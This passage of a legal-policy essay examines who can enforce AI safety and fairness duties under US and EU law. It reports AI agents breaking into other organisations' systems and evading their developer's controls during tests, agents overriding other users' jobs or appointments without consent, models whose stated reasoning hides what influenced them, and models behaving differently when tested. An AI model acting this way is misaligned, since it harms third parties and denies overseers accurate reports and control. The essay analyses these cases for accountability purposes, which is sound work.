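The NAACP's suit should satisfy this rule if some of its members live close enough to breathe the exhaust or have changed their habits to avoid it. A person in Oregon who is merely angry about the turbines could not sue. A risk of future harm can sometimes support a court order if it is imminent, but under *TransUnion* it generally isn't enough for damages.

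A right to have one's interests weighed is hard to enforce under this rule. Suppose Congress required AI models to give some weight to the interests of the people they negotiate with, and a landlord's model ignored a tenant's interests. If the tenant paid $50 a month more as a result, she lost money and could probably sue. If she got the same lease that a fairer model would have offered, she suffered no concrete harm, and a federal court would almost certainly dismiss her case even though the model broke the law. The same would be true of a suit against directors who never thought about their neighbours but happened to choose the right policy.

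State courts don't have to follow *TransUnion*, so California could let people sue in its courts over a failure to consider their interests. It would then have to address the concerns about nuisance suits and judges interfering in companies' decisions, which are why the benefit corporation statutes don't let affected people sue.

### Losses that tort law leaves out

Tort law works best for people like Adams, who suffer serious physical harm that a court can trace to one company. Negligence law can also change behaviour before anyone is harmed, because a developer that expects to pay damages for attacks has a reason to hire reviewers.

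The incentive is weaker for the largest risks. If a model could do $10 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion, the shareholders can lose at most a tenth of that. Many victims would never be paid, and the company would have too little reason to prevent the disaster. People also have little reason to sue over small losses. If a shopping agent costs each of ten million people $3, none of them will sue alone, though a class action might work if they all lost the money in the same way.

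Purely financial losses are even harder to recover. In 2015 a leak at a gas storage field near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. California's supreme court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses couldn't recover in negligence, because they had suffered no injury to their persons or property and such claims could multiply without any sensible limit. A translator whose clients have switched to ChatGPT has an even weaker claim, because she lost money to a competitor rather than through an accident, and the law doesn't treat ordinary competition as a wrong.

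Some of an AI developer's most important decisions also involve no carelessness. Suppose its safety team has time for only one project this year, and can protect either children from manipulative chatbots or old people from automated fraud. Both choices are reasonable. If the team chooses the children, a pensioner who later loses her savings to fraud would have to show that leaving her unprotected was careless, and the company could truthfully answer that it was protecting children. Patagonia's remote workers were in a similar position, since an employer can usually close a remote team for any lawful reason. The balancing duty applies to these choices, but only shareholders can enforce it.

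## Who can enforce AI safety laws?

Tort law mostly deals with injuries after they happen. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to look for some dangers in advance and report on them. All three leave enforcement mainly to officials, and none contains a general private right of action, which would let anyone affected sue a developer for breaking the rules.

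| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Largest fine | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Report an incident to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Ask officials to act |
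| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (enforced since August 2026) | Document models; assess and reduce the largest risks | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Complain about some products; later, ask for an explanation of some decisions |

A developer with $50 billion in annual sales could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion in fines, and California up to $1 million per violation.

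### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, each of which must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics, such as the use of outside evaluators and protection against theft of the model. The developer decides what to promise on each topic and is then legally required to follow the framework.

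SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Most of the harms that people are suing OpenAI over, including the suicides, are far below that scale, and a translator's lost income doesn't count.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's annual summary will leave out names.

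OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

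Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. When Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its safety practices in November, his main claims were public nuisance and deception, which don't depend on SB 53 and could cost the company much more.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that, at that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

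OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

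OpenAI's timing is hard to defend. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead used the safety report released with the model to explain what its framework had meant. A court might still side with the company, because judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. But SB 53's good-faith exception is for misleading statements and doesn't expressly cover a developer that breaks its own framework by honestly misreading it.

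The Midas Project could send its evidence to the attorney general and talk to reporters, but it had no right to a decision or to see OpenAI's test results. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Seven months after the release, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation.

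The group might also have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money through a company's unlawful conduct ask a court to stop it, sometimes even if the law the company broke gives them no right to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that staff time an organisation diverts to dealing with the conduct can count as a loss. OpenAI would surely argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. Even if the group overcame that argument, it could get a court order but no damages.

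### OpenAI's narrower framework

The Codex complaint concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company last updated in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI can now face SB 53 penalties for violating the newer framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the older one.

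The group compared the two policies and found several promises missing from the newer one. Under the older policy, OpenAI would stop developing a model further once it reached a critical level of ability in areas such as hacking or biological research. The older policy also commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations, while the newer one says it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one largely covers models it has released. The Hugging Face agents were still in testing, so the difference over internal use could matter a great deal. SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use, and the attorney general could argue that OpenAI's doesn't cover it adequately.

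In OpenAI's defence, the older policy is still in effect, and the company has acted on it by pausing some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level in hacking. In August it announced that it would update the policy. A company that promises more than the law requires may reasonably not want to risk a fine for every extra promise.

But SB 53 gives every developer the same reason to promise little in the document that the law makes binding. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could still act if OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the older policy and didn't, unless the good-faith exception applied.

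### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and signed the resulting amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. This lowered them from $10 million to $1 million for a developer's first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act creates no private right of action.

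The main difference from California is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office will share enforcement with the attorney general, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. The department also gets broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and might be able to use it to specify what a framework must contain. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid penalties by writing a weaker framework.

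### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can investigate a developer much more thoroughly than either state can. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can first demand documents (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If they aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A developer that withholds information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models.

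The Commission began using these powers within a month. On September 1 it said it had sent information requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

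By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had opened no formal case. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, and said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, which some lawyers think puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer must assess what its model might do to the public after release, but not what it might do to a hospital's network during a test. That would be odd, but courts sometimes accept such results when a law's wording requires them.

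Any fine is probably a long way off. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, after opening proceedings in December 2023. The AI Office may find it hard to move faster. In the months before it gained its new powers, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

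### Complaints and explanations in Europe

Anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the relevant authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint "into account", but it doesn't have to reach a decision on it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). Europe's data protection law is stronger here because it lets people take an authority to court if it ignores their complaint for three months.

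The AI Office has an online form for these complaints, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* limits it to products that the office supervises itself. These include chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model, so ChatGPT and Claude should qualify. Consumers and public interest groups can use the form, but not anonymously, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. National authorities deal with most other products. Several countries had not yet appointed theirs when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed their progress in 2026.

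Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. Neither channel clearly covers a hospital that an AI agent attacked during a test, because the hospital has no complaint about a product and builds nothing on the model. It could still write to the Commission, which would probably take notice of something so serious.

Consumer organisations have more power than individuals. A 2020 directive lets approved organisations enforce a list of EU laws in court, including the AI Act. They can seek an order to stop a breach that harms consumers collectively and, in some cases, compensation. This could help ChatGPT's users, but it is much less useful to people who are harmed by a model without being anyone's customers.

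*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions made using AI. Suppose an employer uses a hiring model to reject a job applicant, and she thinks the decision harmed her fundamental rights. She can ask the employer to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't let her demand this from the model's developer or require the employer to reconsider, but the explanation might give her the evidence she needs for a discrimination claim.

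The right under Article 86 covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and migration. A tenant whose landlord negotiates the rent through a model probably can't use this right. The EU has also delayed the rules that classify these systems, which now apply from December 2027, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before then.

### Employees as sources

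Officials depend heavily on what developers tell them, and often only a developer's staff can correct its account. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know. They doubted that special corporate structures would change this. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the letter.

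Events at OpenAI two years later supported the letter's argument. In May 2026, staff saw the company's agents exchanging messages, two months before the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. An official who had heard about the messages in May could have questioned OpenAI about them then.

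SB 53 protects employees who report such things. If a developer punishes an employee for a protected report, she can sue, ask for a quick court order and recover her lawyers' fees. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This puts her in a far stronger position than a shareholder who sues over the balancing duty.

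SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although developers often use them for testing. An employee's report must also concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw the agents' messages in May would have needed reasonable cause to believe that they showed either. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of other illegal conduct, but many decisions that hurt people are legal.

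The EU's channel is open to more people, since anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while they answer officials' questions. EU legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began only on August 2, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

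### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

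The researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts what the three shared or whether sharing it was dangerous. A developer has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as an unfixed security flaw. But if Korbak's account is right, SB 53 may not help him, because it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Evaluators need frank answers from a developer's staff, so the law leaves one of the most useful kinds of conversation for safety researchers unprotected.

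### A federal law

Congress could override much of this state law, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

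Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The effect on people outside the company depends heavily on which laws are overridden. If Congress overrode only laws like SB 53, most affected people would lose few rights they could enforce themselves, though employees might lose their right to sue over retaliation.

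They would lose far more if Congress also overrode ordinary negligence, product liability and consumer law. Both injured people and state officials rely on those laws. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI makes all three kinds of claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The states that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in cited consumer protection and privacy laws, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows.

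### Should enforcement be left to officials?

Officials can get expertise that most plaintiffs couldn't afford. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can also inspect a model before anyone is hurt. Officials can keep dangerous details secret too. An incident report may explain exactly how an agent broke into a system, and the plaintiff's lawyers and experts in a private suit would want to read it.

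Central enforcement is also more consistent. If thousands of people could sue over OpenAI's framework, judges might read the same ambiguous sentence differently. Christoph thinks the Commission's central role will avoid the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of Europe's data protection law by authorities in 27 countries. Private suits might also make developers' promises even vaguer than the threat of a fine already does.

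The usual objections are that officials may do nothing or may be captured, coming to serve the industry they oversee even without being bribed. The AI Office needs developers' cooperation to understand their models, and the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign its code of practice. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it could also make officials slow to doubt companies they deal with regularly. In the United States, AI industry money has already reached an attorney general's election campaign.

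So far, officials have responded fairly quickly to the most alarming events. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the Commission asked questions even sooner. The Codex complaint was less dramatic, and the public still doesn't know whether anyone investigated it.

Private suits would therefore be most useful for duties that are easy to check and unlikely to make headlines. A judge doesn't need to understand AI to see whether a developer published its reasons within 30 days of changing its framework. For such duties, California could borrow the Clean Air Act's compromise and let a watchdog group sue over a missing document if the attorney general hasn't acted within 60 days of being notified.

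## Who can check how an AI system weighs people's interests?

AI safety laws mostly concern disasters, but AI models also make many small decisions that help one person and disadvantage another. An assistant might book the last table at a restaurant or move somebody's appointment. A stranger who thinks a model treated her unfairly can't sue it, so she has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

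After the chatbot on its website misinformed a customer about a bereavement discount, Air Canada argued in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, though in this case the customer knew whose chatbot it was.

### The scan that moved

Suppose a warehouse worker takes an unpaid morning off for a scan at a busy clinic. Another patient has told his AI assistant to get him a scan that week. The assistant is an app that a small company built on a large developer's model. The clinic's booking system lets the assistant change other people's appointments, and the assistant moves the worker's scan to the following month. She finds out at the front desk, after losing $120 in wages.

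She probably can't learn much more. The clinic's log may record that another patient's software made the change, but medical privacy rules would usually stop the clinic from telling her whose. She doesn't know which company sold the app or which model it runs on. Europe's right to an explanation of some AI decisions probably wouldn't cover this one.

Even the people involved can see only part of what happened. The patient can see what he asked for and what the assistant reported back. The app company may have a record of every step. But if the app runs on one of OpenAI's reasoning models, both may see at most a summary of how the model reached its decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company hides the full reasoning partly because it may contain undesirable material and partly for competitive reasons.

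Suppose she somehow tracks everyone down. The patient would say he wanted an appointment that week and never told the assistant to move anybody. The app company would blame the clinic's system for allowing the change and say its own engineers never programmed the assistant to do this. The developer would say that it supplies a general model and that the companies using it are responsible for what they build. These answers are all fairly reasonable, but none gets her $120 back. If she sued for negligence, she would also have the problem that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

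The clinic is the most likely to help her, because she is its patient. It could offer her an earlier scan, and it could stop outside software from editing other patients' appointments. The app company could fix the problem only for its own customers. The developer could make its model more careful everywhere it is used, but it is the hardest for her to reach.

### What developers tell their models about strangers

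OpenAI tells its models to consider the likely preferences of third parties, as well as those of users and business customers, when they interpret instructions. It also tells them to favour approaches that are easy to reverse and "minimally disruptive", both to the user and to "non-users". An assistant that followed this rule would have looked for a free slot first and asked its user before moving anyone.

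But a stranger's interests count mainly as a guide to what someone else's instructions mean. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. A stranger can't give the assistant instructions, and the user and the assistant agree on which side effects are acceptable without her. Users can't override OpenAI's rules against serious harms such as violence, but moving a routine scan is far less serious.

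OpenAI also forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality, so the assistant shouldn't report its own user for jumping a queue. The rule is sensible, since a model that got the facts wrong could do a lot of damage, but it means the worker can't count on the assistant to tell her what happened.

Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, and that it explains the reasoning behind its values to guide how the model balances conflicting interests. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, but should not represent that side's interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety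 codes that protect other people. According to Lawfare, the constitution's values take priority over any other instructions from Anthropic or a user.

The comparison with a contractor helps up to a point, but a contractor can look up how far a building must stand from the neighbour's fence. No code sets out when one patient's assistant may move another patient's scan, so Claude has to judge that for itself.

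On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own MAI models, to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It deals largely with human control. Models may not hide their reasoning or resist being shut down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code outranks the policies of the businesses that deploy the models, which outrank users' preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. The businesses "assume responsibility" for using the models appropriately, so Microsoft would presumably send the worker to the app company.

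Outsiders have some say in the rules. OpenAI has revised its specification many times in response to feedback forms and public criticism, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on its draft. TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour* reports that Anthropic presents its constitution as a way for outsiders to tell intended from unintended behaviour. The worker could use any of this to argue for a better rule, but none of the three developers seems to have promised outsiders a decision on how a model treated them.

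### Does a specification bind the developer?

A specification mostly states what the developer is aiming for. OpenAI says its specification is "not a claim" that its models already behave this way perfectly, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Its models fall short because training lags behind the document, accidentally teaches them something else or can't cover every situation. Hennis reports that Microsoft likewise calls its draft a north star and does not yet train its models on it.

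This makes it hard to accuse a developer of deceiving people when a model breaks the rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acts against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. A developer would take a similar risk by advertising an assistant as always fair to strangers, but much less risk by publishing a target and admitting to missing it.

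Specifications also contain statements about the developer's own conduct, and these are easier to prove false. OpenAI states that its public specification is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave. It also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. If OpenAI secretly trained ChatGPT to disregard strangers' interests in favor of paying users, an attorney general could argue that the first statement was a lie, but would probably need internal documents to prove it.

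The worker would have much more trouble suing for deception herself. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. He didn't claim to have lost anything because of the statements, but California then let anybody sue over false advertising on the public's behalf, and in 2002 the state's supreme court let his case go ahead. In 2004, voters limited such suits to people who had lost money because of the conduct. In a case about false statements, that generally means people who relied on them. The worker lost $120 because an assistant moved her scan, not because she relied on anything in the Model Spec.

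Contract law is not much more promising. The patient who used the assistant accepted its terms of service, but the other patient didn't. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a California employee who said she had been underpaid tried to sue her employer's payroll company. The state's supreme court held that an outsider can enforce a contract only if, among other conditions, the parties had a motivating purpose to benefit her. Her contract claim failed because the employer had hired the payroll company for its own benefit. A patient who signs up for a booking assistant surely has even less intention of benefiting other patients.

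The app companies want access to the clinic's calendar, so the clinic could write a better contract. It could make them promise not to move other patients without asking, and to pay a fixed sum to anyone their software displaced. If the contract let displaced patients enforce that promise, the worker would have a simple claim for the money.

### Comparing behaviour with the written rule

Testers can compare a model's behaviour with its specification, whether or not the specification is legally binding. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI used 596 short conversations to test 225 specific points in the Model Spec, with a note for each one on what would count as compliance. The model GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. Of the replies from GPT-4o, an older model, 72 percent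 passed, compared with 87 percent of those from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

GPT-5 Thinking, which did the grading, got the top score, 89 percent. It may have graded its own replies generously, although OpenAI's researchers checked their notes against human judgments. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its questions by importance or by how often such situations come up. The published test also leaves out agents that take actions, so it couldn't have caught the assistant that moved the scan, though OpenAI tests agents separately and internally.

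To find out how much weight a model gives to strangers, a tester needs cases in which helping the user hurts someone else. She could ask an assistant to book a scan this week at a clinic where that means moving another patient's appointment. She would write four versions in which the other patient loses nothing, loses an hour, waits an extra month or misses the early diagnosis of a cancer, keep everything else the same, and run each version a few hundred times. If the assistant moved the other patient equally often in all four, it would be giving that patient's interests no weight. If it refused only in the cancer version, the tester would know roughly how large a loss it takes to stop the assistant. She could then swap the two patients' situations to see whether that threshold changes when the user has more to lose.

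In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases, which the researchers found often pointed to a contradiction or gap in the specifications for how models should behave. Where a specification is that unclear, a model can treat a stranger badly without clearly breaking any rule.

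### Agents that share a calendar

Testing single requests doesn't show what happens when many people's assistants compete for the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a clinic's calendar, a computing budget, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents each serving one user, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

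The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. A run counted as a success for an urgent patient only if she got in before her deadline and the patient whose appointment was moved got a new one. When the facts about urgent patients arrived in pieces over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93 percent of the time as a single agent and 57 percent as a team. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 85 percent of the time as a single agent and 70 percent as a team. When all the facts arrived in one call, Sol's team did nearly as well as its single agent, but Opus 5's team was still 12 points behind its single agent.

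The routine patients' position is the closest in the study to the warehouse worker's. But the score combines the two outcomes, so she can't tell from it how often an agent got its own user in and left the other patient with nothing.

Opus 5's agents often made the opposite mistake. When one of their patients missed her deadline, it was usually because they had booked her for a later day to avoid moving someone else's routine appointment. The person with the routine appointment might welcome this, but the delay could seriously harm an urgent patient.

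The researchers then gave every agent three extra instructions, including not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5's teams and from 65 to 92 percent for those of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5. Both models' teams then did better than a single agent without those instructions. A few instructions from whoever deploys a model can evidently change how it treats people, so someone who tests the model without them may learn little about how it behaves in a particular clinic.

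The computing scenarios make it harder to say what good weighing would be. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually got more valuable work done in total. A tester who looked only at the total would therefore prefer the agents that interfered, while a researcher whose job they stopped would disagree. Before running the test, somebody has to decide how to count such losses.

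Some of what looks like indifference is a technical fault. In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model. The request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before receiving it. House rules against overriding people helped the Claude teams somewhat. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages seems to have worked better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with the check, the agents honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent of reruns without it.

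Paliskara and colleagues relied on Claude models to judge whether agents had consented to interference, and didn't compare those judgments with people's. They also mainly studied users with competing requests, each of whom had their own agent. Strangers who have no agent and made no request may well fare worse.

### Independent audits

These tests are expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios once with one team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Paliskara and colleagues think most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. Developers can, so without outside funding, most of the evidence about how models treat strangers will come from the companies that sell the models.

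An auditor also needs the exact version of the model, the app company's instructions and the tools the agent could use. The app company and the developer each hold some of this, and neither has to share it with a charity that asks. European officials can demand access to a model, but they will probably focus on more serious dangers than lost appointments.

Rare harms are hard to rule out even with full access. If an auditor runs 3,000 bookings through an assistant and sees no harm, she can be 95 percent confident that it harms someone in fewer than one in 1,000 bookings. An assistant that made ten million bookings a day could still be harming almost 10,000 people daily. A single correction to the model could help all of those people at once, unlike a court order against one company's board.

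A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. OpenAI tells its models to act as if their side effects were real even when the models are probably in a simulation, but an auditor can't assume they comply. She could check by building some of her tests from records of real bookings and seeing whether the results changed.

### Stated reasons and rerun decisions

An auditor can have an AI model decide a case again with one fact about the people affected changed and almost nothing else changed. If an assistant moves patients with public insurance twice as often as otherwise identical patients with private insurance, repeated runs will show it, whatever reasons the assistant gives. A judge who reviews a board's decision has to rely on minutes, emails and testimony, and can't ask Patagonia's directors to decide again as if only the remote workers' location had changed to California.

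Those reasons can be misleading. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are nearly two years old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more accurately, but an assistant's statement that it considered the other patient is still weak evidence that it did.

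Directors can also write minutes that hide their real reasons, but a model's account can be checked by experiment as long as the evidence exists. Developers retire old models and app companies delete their logs, so by the time the worker finds out what happened to her scan, nobody may be able to rerun the decision.

### Should AI systems owe duties themselves?

Some legal scholars want the law to put duties on AI systems directly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users even when doing so is illegal, and want developers to design agents that refuse unlawful instructions. An agent would be a legal actor, which has duties, but not a legal person, which also has rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a response to the paper, explains that the proposal combines advance approval of an agent's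 design with penalties afterwards.

The proposal tries to address a gap in liability. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who starts a company staffed by AI agents and lets them work unsupervised. The agents might do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. They aren't legal persons, and a court may struggle to hold the founder liable for what they chose to do.

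*The Law-Following AI Framework* notes a technical objection that nobody can simply write obedience to the law into modern models, because developers train them instead of programming them line by line. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal requests and measure how often it does, but can't promise that the model always will.

Laws written for people may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, a patient does nothing wrong by phoning a clinic every morning to ask about cancellations, but ten thousand AI assistants checking every second could take every free slot before anyone without an assistant had a chance. The paper suggests that legislators may need to change the law, and that developers might design systems to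 accept law as a standard for their conduct, rather than follow it only to avoid penalties. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

A more basic problem for the worker is that moving her scan may have been legal. Even if it was illegal, an agent with no money couldn't pay her, so the law would need to make a company pay. It might be simpler to put the duty on that company from the start.

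Other scholars would treat AI systems as fiduciaries, with duties of loyalty like those of a lawyer or a trustee. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out how engineers might build such systems in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These duties could protect users from an assistant that quietly favours its maker's advertisers. Lina Khan and David Pozen questioned an earlier version of the idea, aimed at online platforms, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users when its directors owe loyalty to shareholders whose profits depend on exploiting those users. The balancing duty may ease this conflict in a public benefit corporation.

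Loyalty to the user doesn't help a stranger, though, and could easily hurt her. A lawyer must be honest with the other side but is supposed to win for her client. If the patient's assistant owed him that kind of loyalty, it would have more reason to move the worker's scan. It couldn't owe the worker the same loyalty, because she and the patient wanted the same slot.

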